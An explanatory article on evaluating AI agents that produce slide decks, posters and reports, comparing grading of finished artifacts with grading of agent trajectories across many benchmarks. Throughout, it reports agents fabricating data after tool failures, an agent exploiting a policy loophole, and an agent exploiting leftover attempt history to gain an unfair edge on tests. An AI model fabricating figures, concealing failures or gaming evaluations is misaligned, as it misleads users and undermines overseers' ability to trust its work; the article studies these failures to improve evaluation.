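# Judging the finished work or the process: evaluating AI agents that make slides, posters, web pages and reports

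## What can be judged when an agent makes a deck, a poster or a report

An AI agent is a language model that works through many steps with tools, such as a search engine, a code interpreter or a file editor, until it has completed a task. Agents now make slide decks, posters, web pages and long reports with citations, which people show to boards, clients and conference audiences. Developers evaluate this work to compare systems and to train new ones. An evaluator can grade the artifact (the finished file), the process (everything the agent did to make it), or both, a choice that hardly arises with a chatbot's one-line answer. Researchers disagree about which is right, partly because they measure different things under the same names.

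### Agents and their records

An agent works in a loop. The model reads the request, calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next call, continuing until it marks the task complete or runs out of steps. Engineers call the software that runs this loop the harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) points out that evaluating "an agent" always means evaluating a model and a harness together. A model's result in one harness may therefore not hold in another.

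The loop leaves a record, which different authors call a trajectory, a trace or a transcript. For a slide deck, it would hold the request, the files the agent opened and the text that came back, the drafts, the script behind each chart, any screenshots the agent took of its slides, and its closing message. *ArchEval v0.5* (2026), a test of agents that design computer architectures, logs every file change, the results of automatic checks and the time of each step, but it logs the model's reasoning only where that is visible. A trajectory therefore records actions, but not necessarily the reasons for them. It can also contain false statements. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by saying it has booked a flight, but someone has to check the booking database to find out whether the reservation exists.

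### Why there is no answer key

A slide deck has no single correct version, whereas a sum has one right answer and a program either passes its tests or fails them. Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2026) observe in *UniPPTBench* that the same input can yield many equally valid presentations, with different storylines, layouts and styles. *An Evaluation-Centric Paradigm for Scientific Visualization Agents* (2025) describes the same difficulty with scientific images, where two very different pictures can reveal the same insight. Its proposed remedies include adding constraints to the task until few solutions remain and testing short steps with no branching. Both make grading easier, but they also make the task less like what a person would ask for.

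Experts may disagree when they judge reports. Anthropic notes that a market scan, due diligence for an acquisition and a scientific report call for different standards of completeness, and that the right answer can change as the reference material changes.

Two people who agree on a deck's purpose may still weigh its qualities differently. A deck can be accurate but dull, or lively but hard to read from the back of the room. It can also look perfect but annoy the person who has to update it, because every chart is a picture. Evaluators call the missing quality editability. Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026), who test agents on the work of junior investment bankers in *BankerToolBench*, write that a spreadsheet or presentation can be suboptimal "in countless ways".

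Anyone can see most of these faults, but checking fidelity, meaning whether the source material supports everything the artifact states, requires the source. A viewer can't tell from a bar chart alone whether the bars have the right height. *DEEPCHART* (Tang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) calls the errors that survive in a good-looking chart "hidden hallucinations" and scores charts and their underlying data separately. Eight models drew charts from long reports supplied as page images. On average, the charts passed 45% of the questions about their appearance and adherence to the request, while the models scored 0.149, on a scale from 0 to 1, for recovering the right source figures. The measures differ, so the exact size of the gap means little, but even Gemini 3 Pro, which drew the best charts (0.74), scored only 0.20 for the figures.

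### A board deck with one invented chart

The rest of this discussion uses an invented example. A company asks an agent to turn a 34-page report into a 12-slide deck for its board. The report's table of sales by region is a scanned image, and the agent's PDF reader returns only the table's title. The agent does not mention this. It makes up plausible sales figures, types them into a short script, draws a polished bar chart and places it on slide 7, with the report cited as the source.

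A board member who looks at the deck sees twelve tidy slides and a clear chart with labeled axes. Slide 7 looks no different from a slide made with real data. A more careful viewer who has the report can compare the figures with its table and find that they are wrong, but not why, because a misread table and an invented one can lead to the same wrong bars. A reader of the trajectory sees the empty result from the PDF reader, no second attempt, and then a script with sales figures that appear nowhere earlier in the record. That is enough to recognize fabrication, which means inventing data and passing them off as real, without opening the report. However, the trajectory is a poor guide to whether the slides are clear or their colors clash.

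*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) documents a real case. An agent running on the model minimax-m3 was given a meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of earlier studies. A web tool returned a message that the numbers the agent wanted were in image-based tables that were not readable. The agent then wrote a script that filled in average weight gains from an assumed baseline. It used these to calculate effect sizes and confidence intervals, which it reported as findings. The paper adds that such invention was rare and that this case is borderline, because the agent used some genuine values and labeled the step a "reconstruction".

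How often an agent gives a confident wrong answer depends heavily on how its tools fail. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) deliberately broke tools in 2,100 runs of small file and database tasks. Depending on the model, between 6% and 26% of runs ended in a confident wrong answer. The rate was 38% when tools returned partial or degraded data, and 15% when the agent had no permission to open a file. One agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750 because it had received only half the rows. Kaynar and colleagues count this as fabrication although the agent added up real numbers, so their rates overstate how often agents invent data. The four models they tested, including Llama 3.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, were not the strongest available at the time.

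### The file, the run and the system

*Agentic Artifact Creation* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things an evaluation can judge: the delivered artifact, the trajectory and the system. The survey covers 230 systems and 29 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) up to August 2026.

An evaluation of the artifact checks whether the file meets the request and serves its purpose. For the board deck, that includes the number of slides, their legibility, the accuracy of slide 7 and perhaps whether the board understands the company's position afterwards. An evaluation of the trajectory covers how the agent produced the file, including how soon it noticed a fault, whether a repair damaged slides that were already good, and how much time and money it used. Two agents may deliver nearly identical decks even though one checked every figure and the other got them right by luck. The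 paper on scientific visualization makes much the same distinction between outcome-based evaluation, which treats the agent as a black box, and process-based evaluation, which examines its actions and rationale.

Judging the system takes more than one run, because agents behave differently from run to run. Given the same request, an agent may invent the sales figures in one run and admit in the next that it could not read the table. Even careful grading of a single deck cannot show how often the agent invents figures. Evaluators therefore repeat the task, and they may also change the conditions, for instance by breaking a tool.

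Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds 75% of the time has about a 42% chance (0.75³) of succeeding three times in a row. This holds for a single task if the runs are independent, but results across many tasks can be quite different. GPT-5.4, the best of the nine models that Lau and colleagues tested, produced acceptable work on 16% of the banking tasks in a single run and on 13% in all three runs. If the chance of success had been 16% on every task, the second figure would have been about 0.4%. The model was evidently fairly reliable on a small set of tasks and rarely succeeded on the others, a difference that can't be seen from a single average.

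Evaluators have so far focused mostly on artifacts. Wang and colleagues compare 18 representative test protocols, only three of which measure any property of the system beyond task success.

From here on, "process" has only its usual meaning, the making of the artifact. In work on presentations, it can also mean giving the talk. *DeepSlide* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses separate scoreboards for the artifact and the "delivery process", which covers pacing, narrative and preparation. The board deck could do very well on the delivery scoreboard, with a good script and well-timed slides, and still contain the invented chart.

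### What the evaluator looks at, and who decides

Wang and colleagues also distinguish the evidence used in an evaluation from the person or program that judges it. A designer and a program that measures margins will find different faults in the same picture of slide 7. The survey lists six kinds of evidence, and the board deck has an example of each.

| Evidence | For the board deck | What it leaves open |
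|---|---|---|
| Reference inputs | The request and the 34-page report | Whether the report itself is correct |
| Structured state | The text boxes and chart objects in the slide file | Whether the figures in the chart are true |
| Rendered output | Pictures of the twelve slides | Where the figures came from |
| Runtime behavior | Whether the file opens and its links work | Anything that nobody tried |
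| Construction history | The trajectory | Steps missing from the log |
| Use outcomes | What the board understands and decides | Which slide led to a bad decision |

Four kinds of judge can use this evidence. A rule is a fixed program that can, for example, count the slides or compare each number in a chart with a table. A specialist model does one narrow job, such as reading the text in an image. A model judge is a general language model, often one that also accepts images, which reads the criteria and the evidence and returns a verdict. The fourth kind is people, either experts or members of the intended audience. According to Anthropic, rules are cheap and repeatable but reject valid work that takes a form their author did not expect. Model judges can handle free-form work, but their verdicts vary and need to be calibrated against human verdicts. People set the standard, but they are slow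 and expensive.

Zhao, Tang, Lau and their colleagues all use model judges for at least part of their scores. Some of these judges are themselves agents. The one that Lau and colleagues use can open spreadsheets and run code, and it agreed with human bankers 88% of the time, about as often as the bankers agreed with one another (85%). According to the visualization paper, judges that look at pictures tend to overlook subtle visual details and to mistake a difference of style for a difference of meaning, and their verdicts shift with the wording of the instructions or the order of the images.

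The material the judge is given matters at least as much. Zhao and colleagues deliberately damaged decks that an agent had compiled from several documents, by removing content, weakening the links between sources and adding repetition. The average score for general quality fell by 0.2%, while a score for coverage of the sources, which requires a comparison with a list of their key points, fell by 12%. A judge with access to the sources can still miss faults. Wang and colleagues warn that a model judge may share the blind spots of the model that made the artifact. This can happen with the board deck. If the judge opens the report with the same PDF reader as the agent, the sales table is blank for the judge too, and it has nothing to compare slide 7 with.

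To make verdicts more consistent, evaluators often replace a single overall mark with a checklist of yes/no questions, which may be specific to one task. The requirements for one task in *PresentBench* (2026) range from correct spelling, which anyone can check from the slides, to an exact match between every data point in a chart and the original figure in a textbook, which requires having the textbook. The score is usually the share of questions answered yes, sometimes with weights. The checklists of Lau and colleagues average 150 items, with weights from 1 for the least important to 10 for critical ones. Suppose that a checklist for the board deck has 150 items with an average weight of 5, for a total of 750 points, and that the deck fails only one critical item, the accuracy of slide 7. It scores 740 out of 750, or 98.7%. Lau and colleagues also report how many deliverables pass every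 critical item, a test that this deck would fail.

### Measuring agreement between judges

To find out whether an automatic judge can stand in for people, researchers let both rank the same decks and compare the two orders. A common measure is Spearman's rank correlation, with the symbol ρ (the Greek letter rho). For n items without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. The result is 1 for the same order, −1 for the reverse order and close to 0 for orders that have nothing to do with each other.

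Suppose that people rank five decks A, B, C, D, E from best to worst, and that a model judge ranks them B, A, C, E, D. Four decks are one place out, so Σd² = 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. A second judge agrees with the people except that it puts deck A last, giving B, C, D, E, A. Deck A is four places out and the others are one place out each, so Σd² = 20 and ρ = 0. With so few items, misplacing a single deck can lower the correlation from 1 to 0.

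Zhao and colleagues report a rank correlation between automatic scores and human preferences of 0.52 for decks made from vague requests, against 0.92 for decks made from documents with figures and charts. The lower correlation is based on eight systems, and two of them account for most of the disagreement. Canvas ranked second by automatic score but sixth by human preference, while Kimi ranked last by score but fourth by preference.

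When Zhao and colleagues replaced their Gemini judge with a GPT judge, the two rankings of systems correlated above 0.9 in every setting. This shows that the ranking does not depend much on the choice of judge, but both judges could still be wrong. If both found the sales table on slide 7 blank, for example, they would agree about that slide.

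## The case for judging only the finished work

A company that hires a designer to make a poster looks at the poster and seldom asks to see the drafts. Supporters of judging only the finished work would treat agents the same way, for four reasons. First, the client receives the file, not the log of how the agent made it. Second, many routes lead to good work, so a grader who insists on one route penalizes unexpected solutions. Third, finished work can be compared across systems built in very different ways. Fourth, outsiders often cannot see how a commercial product did its work. Supporters accept that developers may still read the logs to find bugs, but they think the score should depend only on the finished work.

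### What the client pays for

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects and evaluates their work from the client's point of view. Scale AI, a data company that developed the index with the Center for AI Safety, chose freelance work because each project is self-contained and comes with a clear brief and a price. According to Human Resources Director's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* (2026), evaluators asked only whether a client would actually pay for the work. Udari Madhushani Sehwag, a research lead at Scale AI, gave the magazine the example of a window design that looks beautiful but that nobody would pay for because its dimensions are wrong.

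As the window shows, judging the outcome can cover more than looks. Slide 7 of the board deck would fail because its figures do not match the report. It would fail whether the agent invented the figures or misread the table, since the harm to the board is the same.

This argument depends on the file and its sources being enough to reveal whatever the client would care about. That is reasonable for the dimensions of a window, but less so for a market forecast that nobody can check for a year, or for a report with sixty citations, where the client is partly paying for someone to have read them. The argument also depends on treating each job as a single purchase, but a company that orders a deck every quarter needs to know how often the agent gets one wrong. Supporters can answer that repeated tests would show this, as long as the evaluators can recognize a bad deck.

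### Many routes to the same deck

An agent could read the scanned sales table with text-recognition software or by looking at an image of the page. A grader who requires the software would mark down an agent that used the image, even if it got every figure right. Anthropic warns against this in its January 2026 guide, concluding that "it's often better to grade what the agent produced, not the path it took". Its engineers describe a common instinct to check that an agent made particular tool calls in the right order. They found such tests too rigid because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not anticipate.

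Anthropic also recommends a fair amount of process checking. It says that grading the transcript of a coding task is often useful once tests cover the outcome. Its security-fix example includes a check that the agent read the login code, edited a file and ran the tests, although Anthropic adds that most teams rely in practice on unit tests and a rubric for code quality. Its customer-refund example includes a check that the agent verified the customer's identity. That step matters in itself, because paying the right person without checking who they are is still a fault. Anthropic also advises giving partial credit, because a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund has done better than one that fails immediately.

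In the guide's best-known example, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy while working on a flight-booking problem from τ2-bench, a test of customer-service agents. It failed the test as written, but in Anthropic's judgment it "actually came up with a better solution for the user". The case supports outcome grading less than it may seem to, because Anthropic offers it as an example of the limits of fixed tests in general, and a grader that compares the final booking with a single expected result would also reject the solution. The solution was also better for the user, but an airline might not want its own agent to search for loopholes. Grading the outcome protects unexpected solutions only if the grader can accept an unexpected outcome, and somebody still has to decide whose interests count.

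Graders that check outcomes can be just as rigid as graders that check the steps an agent took. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, Opus 4.5 initially scored 42%. An Anthropic researcher then found several faults in the test, including a grader that rejected "96.12" for not matching "96.124991…". Fixing the faults and using a less restrictive harness raised the score to 95%. Outcome grading can also be too lenient. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by looking at the history of earlier attempts, which was still in the test environment. This is visible in the trajectory but probably not in the final answer.

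For this reason Anthropic does not take scores at face value until someone has read some of the transcripts. When an agent fails a task, the transcript shows whether it made a real mistake or the grader rejected a valid solution. Anthropic therefore favors grading mainly the outcome and using the transcript to check the grader, which is a milder position than its most quotable sentence suggests.

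### Comparing systems that have little in common

Slide generators work in at least three ways. Gamma fills in templates, Zhipu's product writes web code, and Google's NotebookLM draws each slide as a single image. A score based on code quality therefore couldn't be applied to NotebookLM's slides. In *SlidesGen-Bench*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) solve this by grading pictures of the slides. They reason that "the final output of any slide generator is a visual rendering", so an evaluation of the rendering does not depend on how the system produced it. This let them compare nine commercial systems.

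The argument depends on a picture showing everything that matters, but Yang and colleagues grade editability separately because a picture does not show it. Their reasoning supports judging everything the customer receives, not only how it looks.

The case for judging only the finished work also applies to comparisons between agents and people. A professional's deck does not come with a record of every search and draft, so an evaluator scoring a consultant and an agent on the same scale has little to judge except the two decks.

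### Agents against professionals

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues) makes this comparison on tasks drawn from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, in 44 occupations across the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. The full set has 1,320 tasks, and typical deliverables are documents, spreadsheets and presentations. According to the research group Epoch AI, an expert in the field sees the task and two unlabeled deliverables, one from the model and one from a human professional, and ranks them, which gives the model a win, tie or loss. Hiding the labels prevents bias for or against AI, provided that the expert does not recognize a model's style.

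OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of its comparisons, compared with 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Counting ties as successes raises these figures. Suppose that two equally good workers tie in a share t of comparisons. Each wins half of the rest, so each one's rate of wins or ties is

(1 − t)/2 + t = (1 + t)/2.

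If a model and the professionals are equally good and tie 20% of the time, each wins or ties 60% of comparisons, so parity on this measure is above 50%. GPT-5.5's result is still strong. It lost only 15.1% of its comparisons, so it won more often than it lost unless about 70% or more were ties.

OpenAI's later *GPT‑5.6* (July 2026) reports results on a variant called GDPval-AA v2, but as ratings on a points scale, not win rates against professionals. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra gave no GDPval score, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026).

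The Remote Labor Index contains longer and more varied jobs. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* reports that the benchmark has 240 projects in 23 freelance fields, representing more than 6,000 hours of professional work. Half of the projects took a professional about 11.5 hours or more. Human evaluators compare the agent's deliverable with one a client paid a professional to make. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

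The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. In June 2026 the magazine *Human Resources Director* was still presenting the index as a new Scale AI benchmark, with a top score of 4.17%, and Sehwag told the magazine, "I wouldn't expect to see a rapid jump." The top score jumped a month later, when the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

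Early reports, including Clark's *Import AI 464* (2026), gave Fable 5 a success rate of 16.1%. That figure covered only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test, according to the Chinese news article *AI打工大排行* (新智元, 2026). If Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, its rate would have been 14.6%. The newer figure of 15.8% would correspond to 38 successes in 240. By the same arithmetic, GPT-5.5 had 15 successes and Opus 4.8 had 20, which is too small a difference to rank the two with much confidence.

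The new agents had better models, but the Center for AI Safety also gave them a stronger harness, in which a second agent reviews each deliverable as a demanding client would and sends it back for revision. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, against $50 for the others, because its tokens cost more. Developers, unlike clients, have reason to care whether an improvement came from the model or the reviewer, and the automation rate alone can't separate the two effects.

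Careful inspection of the deliverables can be enough to expose a fake. In one project, a client wanted a floor plan and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model of the room was crude and malformed. Anyone who opens the 3D file can see that the picture didn't come from it, without reading a log. But this check is possible only because the agent also delivered the 3D file. If the client had received only the picture, they might have approved a bathroom that nobody had properly modeled.

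GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in 84.9% of comparisons on GDPval and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index. In both tests, people compare the finished work with a professional's, so most of the gap probably comes from the tasks. GDPval consists largely of office documents, while the Remote Labor Index includes 3D design, animation, architecture and audio, in 72 file types. The board deck is much closer to a GDPval task. Neither percentage measures how well agents do professional work in general.

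Brand and Burnham (2026) of Epoch AI, in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on both tests to accompany real usefulness, but note that the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained, so a high score would not mean that an agent could take over a whole profession. Epoch AI has also tried agents on its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standards it applies to its staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report an average of 65% for the two leading models in October. In November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard for an employee, which can be harder to meet than a comparison with one other file.

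### Votes and ratings

Public arenas drop the experts. People see two outputs for the same request and vote for the one they prefer. Arenas usually turn the votes into Elo ratings, a system from chess. If A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected share of wins is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A system with 1,600 points should therefore beat one with 1,500 about 64% of the time. After each vote, A's rating changes by K(S − E_A), where S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and K is a constant that scales the change. With K = 32, the stronger system gains 11.5 points if it wins and loses 20.5 if it loses, so an upset changes the ratings more than an expected result. Its opponent's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. Some arenas instead fit all the ratings at once, using every vote.

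The formula converts GDPval-AA ratings into expected win rates. In July, Fable 5 had 1,759.6 points and GPT-5.6 Sol had 1,747.8, so on the usual 400-point scale Fable 5 would win about 52% of their comparisons. GPT-5.6 Sol would beat GPT-5.5, which had 1,493.7 points, about 81% of the time.

Elo ratings also assume that a single number can describe each system. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A should then beat C about 69% of the time. But voters might prefer A to B for its layout, B to C for its text, and C to A for its pictures.

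A system's rank also varies by task. Wang and colleagues examined the public leaderboards of Design Arena on August 19, 2026. They excluded entries with fewer than 100 votes and converted the Elo ranks for each task into percentiles, from 100 for first place to 0 for last. In the model arena, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranked first on all five tasks. In the agent arena, it was at or near the top for slides, web apps and mobile apps, but only at the 54.3rd percentile for native Android apps, where Fable 5 ranked first. GPT-5.6 Sol was at the 87.5th percentile for slides and the 34.2nd for mobile apps.

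These percentiles show how systems rank but not how far apart they are. With N entries, the system in place r has a percentile of 100 × (N − r)/(N − 1), so 87.5 could mean second of nine or third of seventeen. If many systems have nearly equal ratings, losing a few votes can move a system down many places. Even so, someone who picked an agent for Android work by its rank on slides would have chosen badly. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting each task separately and naming the harness along with the model.

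Arenas gather opinions from many people without a rubric or a reference answer, which suits work where taste matters. They also depend on voters being able to see what makes one output better. A voter who had never read the 34-page report might well prefer the board deck with the invented chart to an accurate one with an acknowledged gap on slide 7.

### When outsiders have no log

Experts and voters can judge any vendor's product as soon as it delivers a file. A process grader also needs the trajectory, and the company that runs the agent controls access to it. Wang and colleagues hold that claims about a trajectory require records of the agent's checks and revisions, any human intervention, and why the agent stopped. If these records are missing, they say, evaluators should report a gap rather than fill it by inference. A comparison of slide generators that required full records would have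 to exclude any product whose vendor withholds them, even a widely used one.

Evaluators may also have access to only part of the process. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle environments without instructions, in a setup that carries what EconoTimes calls an "opaque reasoning state" from one request to the next. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, could still count the agent's actions and compare them with people's, but nobody outside OpenAI could read the agent's reasoning to grade it.

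The time needed to review an agent's process is a weaker reason to judge only the finished work than lack of access to that process. Anthropic notes that reading transcripts by hand is slow and does not scale, and an agent on the Remote Labor Index may work on a project for up to 24 hours. Comparing two slide decks is much quicker, but judging a 3D model or an animation is not, because the evaluator has to open it in professional software and know what to look for. The Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge to save this labor, but the judge put the newest models' success rates at two to three times those found by human graders, so people still do the grading.

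The argument from access applies only to outsiders. Developers have their own agents' logs, and a large customer can make access to those logs a condition of purchase. A buyer who wants to compare several products but lacks that bargaining power can judge only the finished work.

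## How finished slides, posters, web pages and reports are scored

A buyer who can judge only the finished file needs a way to measure its quality, and a developer with hundreds of decks to grade needs one that works without people. Since early 2025, researchers have built several kinds of automatic score, which differ mainly in what the grader compares the file with: general design principles, a model answer, a list of requirements, the source document or nothing. Only a grader that has the company's report, or something based on its sales table, can catch the invented chart on slide 7 of the board deck.

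### Overall ratings and model answers

The simplest method is to show a model judge the deck and ask for marks. Zheng, Guan and colleagues (2025) do this in *PPTAgent* with a method called PPTEval, which uses GPT-4o to mark content, design and coherence from 1 to 5. The judge sees a picture of each slide and marks its content and design. The content should be concise, grammatical and supported by relevant images, and the design should have harmonious colors and a readable layout. PPTEval averages these marks across the slides. For coherence, the judge gives a single mark for the structure of the whole deck, which is higher if the argument develops step by step and includes the necessary background.

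The best version of PPTAgent, the slide generator in the same paper, averaged 3.67, with 3.28 for content, 3.27 for design and 4.48 for coherence. Two older systems scored 2.87 and 3.00. None of the published criteria mentions the source document, so the board deck could get full marks despite its invented chart. The chart might even raise the score, since the judge looks for images that support the text.

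PPTEval also rates only completed decks. PPTAgent running on the model Qwen2-VL averaged 3.51, not far below the best version, but it completed only 43% of its tasks. If every missing deck counted as zero, its average would be about 1.5.

Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoPresent*, compare each slide with a model answer. Their benchmark, SlidesBench, has 585 test tasks, each of which asks for a single slide from a published deck. A program pairs every text box, image and shape in the new slide with its best match in the original and calculates four kinds of similarity. The first is the share of the slide elements, by size, that have a match. The others compare the content, color and position of each pair. For position, the formula is

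similarity = 1 − max(|x_r − x_g|, |y_r − y_g|),

where r is the element in the original, g is its match in the generated slide, and the coordinates run from 0 to 1 across the slide. If the original has a chart on the left and the agent puts it half a slide's width to the right, the chart scores 0.5 for position, even if the new layout is better. Similarity of content is also a weak check on figures, because two sentences that differ in one number still have nearly the same meaning by this measure.

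Because a good slide may look nothing like the original, Ge and colleagues also ask GPT-4o to rate text, images, layout and color from 0 to 5 without a reference slide. These ratings do not affect the overall score. GPT-4o, working with a library of slide-making functions, scored 58.0 out of 100 overall, which is the average of its four similarity scores (66.9) multiplied by the share of its programs that ran (86.7%). DALL-E 3, which draws the whole slide as a picture, scored 50.2, although the text in such pictures was often meaningless. Its position score was almost the same as GPT-4o's (76.1 against 76.3), so misplaced elements cannot explain the difference in their overall scores.

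### Checklists written for one task

*PresentBench*, from March 2026, replaces general questions with a list that people wrote for each task. It has 238 tasks, with source material that averages 34 pages, and an average of 54.1 yes/no items per task in four groups:

- Fundamentals (13.0 items on average) include a clear theme, a logical order and correct spelling.
- Design (17.0 items) includes consistent style, legible text and the absence of overlapping elements.
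- Completeness (12.6 items) covers whether the required content is there, right or wrong.
- Correctness (11.5 items) covers whether that content is right. Missing content counts as wrong.

A fifth group, fidelity, adds one item per slide for checking whether the source material supports everything on it. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, answers each item in a separate call and must answer no if the deck only partly meets the requirement.

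For each group i, a program divides the number of items that the deck passes by the total number of items, N_i, to get a group score s_i. The final score is the plain average of the five group scores:

s = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅) / 5.

*PresentBench* is much stricter than PPTEval. It compared both methods on the same decks, with the results on the same scale, and PPTEval consistently gave higher scores. The best of eight systems on *PresentBench*, Google's NotebookLM, scored 62.5 out of 100. The table gives the results for four of them.

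| System | Fundamentals | Design | Completeness | Correctness | Fidelity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotebookLM | 81.0 | 62.8 | 67.8 | 56.0 | 45.1 | 62.5 |
| Manus 1.6 | 80.1 | 53.7 | 63.6 | 46.2 | 45.4 | 57.8 |
| Gamma | 66.9 | 22.6 | 54.3 | 47.7 | 54.1 | 49.2 |
| Qwen | 53.1 | 21.9 | 29.7 | 29.9 | 44.6 | 35.9 |

NotebookLM's fidelity score means that fewer than half the slides in an average deck passed. The standard is strict, since one wrong figure fails a whole slide. Fidelity also has to be read together with completeness, because a deck with little content has fewer chances for error. Qwen's fidelity score almost equals NotebookLM's, but its decks contained less than a third of the required content. *PresentBench* compares fidelity to a search engine's precision (how much of what it returns is relevant) and correctness to its recall (how much of the relevant material it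 finds).

Scores also depend on the subject. The tasks most similar to the board deck use company earnings releases and economic reports. On these tasks, NotebookLM scored 58.2 and Gamma scored 35.1.

### What one invented chart costs

Suppose that the board deck is perfect apart from slide 7. It has 12 slides and therefore 12 fidelity items, one of which fails. The score is

s = (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 11/12) / 5 = 0.983,

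or 98.3 out of 100. The invented chart has cost 1/12 of 1/5, about 1.7 points. In a deck of 24 slides it would have cost 0.8. A single misspelled word fails one of about 13 items on fundamentals and costs 1.5 points, so the score treats a typo and a made-up sales chart as almost equally serious.

The checklist would probably also have a correctness item about sales by region. If there are 12 correctness items, the deck loses another 1.7 points and ends with 96.7.

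An honest agent might do no better. Imagine that it leaves out the chart and states on slide 7 that it could not read the table. All 12 slides now pass on fidelity, but the missing sales figures fail one completeness item and one correctness item. With 13 completeness items, the score is

s = (1 + 1 + 12/13 + 11/12 + 1) / 5 = 0.968.

The honest deck scores 96.8 and the dishonest one 96.7. The scores are close because an omission loses points for completeness and correctness, while an invention loses points for correctness and fidelity.

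The honest deck can even score lower than the deck with the invented data. *PresentBench* publishes an example of a full checklist, for university lecture slides. Three of its 17 design items cover whether the charts and tables have a consistent style, correct proportions and clear labels, and the judge must answer no to all three if the deck has no charts, tables or diagrams. For the item on proportions, the judge checks only whether the bars fit the numbers shown, not whether those numbers match the source. If the board deck had a similar checklist and the sales chart were its only graphic, leaving it out would lower the score by another 3.5 points. The honest deck would then score 93.3, more than three points below the other deck.

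Equal averaging causes this problem. An evaluator could remove it by multiplying the score by 0 if the deck contains invented data and by 1 if it doesn't. The deck with the invented chart would then fall from 96.7 to 0, while the deck without invented data would keep its 93.3 or 96.8. Lau and colleagues get a similar effect in their banking tasks when they count only the deliverables that pass every critical item.

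Hard conditions make judges' mistakes more serious. If a judge wrongly rejects 2% of sound slides, and its errors are independent, it will reject at least one slide in 21.5% of perfect 12-slide decks (1 − 0.98¹²), and the hard condition would give all of those decks a 0. Under equal averaging, the same errors would lower the average score by only 0.4 points. The condition also has to be narrow. If any failed fidelity item set the score to 0, hardly any deck in the *PresentBench* results would keep its points, since even the best systems fail on about half of their slides. A condition limited to invented figures, with a second check before a deck gets 0, would be more practical.

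### Questions that the artifact should answer

One way to test whether a deck or poster informs its audience is to set a quiz that a reader should be able to answer from the artifact alone. In SlidesGen-Bench, Yang and colleagues use language models to write ten multiple-choice questions for each source document. One model picks out the important points, a second checks them against quotations from the document, and a third turns them into five questions about concepts and five about data. Another model converts the finished slides into text, including the numbers in charts and descriptions of the images. A model then takes the quiz using only this text, and its share of correct answers is the content score.

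Zhipu's slide generator scored highest of the nine systems, at 88.3%. NotebookLM scored 74.2% and Gamma 70.3%. Of 13,023 answers, 19.2% were wrong. In 57.7% of the wrong answers, the slides left out the information, and in 21.9% they gave a different value from the source. Another 6.6% of the wrong answers came from errors in reading the slides, so some decks scored lower than they should have.

The board deck's score depends on which questions the model writes. With a question about the region with the highest sales, the deck would probably lose 10 points out of 100. Without one, the invented chart would not lower the score. If the report contained 50 figures equally worth asking about, five data questions would have a one in ten chance of covering any particular figure. False statements on subjects outside the quiz also go unpenalized, so an agent could add a slide of invented market forecasts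 and keep its score.

Posters suit this method well because their makers must choose what to leave out to fit a long paper onto one page. *Paper2Poster* (2025) combines a quiz with three other kinds of score: visual similarity to posters by the papers' own authors, fluency of the text, and a model judge's ratings on six criteria of appearance and information. GPT-4o's posters looked attractive, but they often contained garbled text and did poorly on the quiz, problems that a rating based on first impressions would have missed.

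*Any2Poster* (2026) extends the method to posters made from eight kinds of source, including web addresses, slide files and videos. It separates verbatim questions, about details such as titles and numbers, from interpretive questions, about the main contribution and its implications. A poster can do well on one kind and badly on the other. A conference visitor deciding whether to read the paper mostly needs the poster to answer the interpretive questions.

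### Claims and citations

A grader can also start from the artifact and check its claims against the source, as Zhao and colleagues do for decks made from long documents. Their judge splits each slide into separate factual claims and gives each claim 1 if the source fully supports it and 0 otherwise. Faithfulness is the average of these scores, multiplied by 10.

Unlike *PresentBench*, which counts slides, this method counts claims. If the board deck makes 120 claims and the five bars on slide 7 are all wrong, it scores 115/120, or 9.6 out of 10. *PresentBench* would count the same error as one failed slide in 12, which gives 9.2 on the same scale. Counting claims measures more exactly how much of the deck is false, but a single false claim then lowers a wordy deck's score very little.

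In these results, appearance was only weakly related to faithfulness. On long documents, NotebookLM scored 8.33 on the general measures and 3.88 for faithfulness, while Kimi scored 6.96 and 8.28. Decks made by people scored 10.00 for faithfulness.

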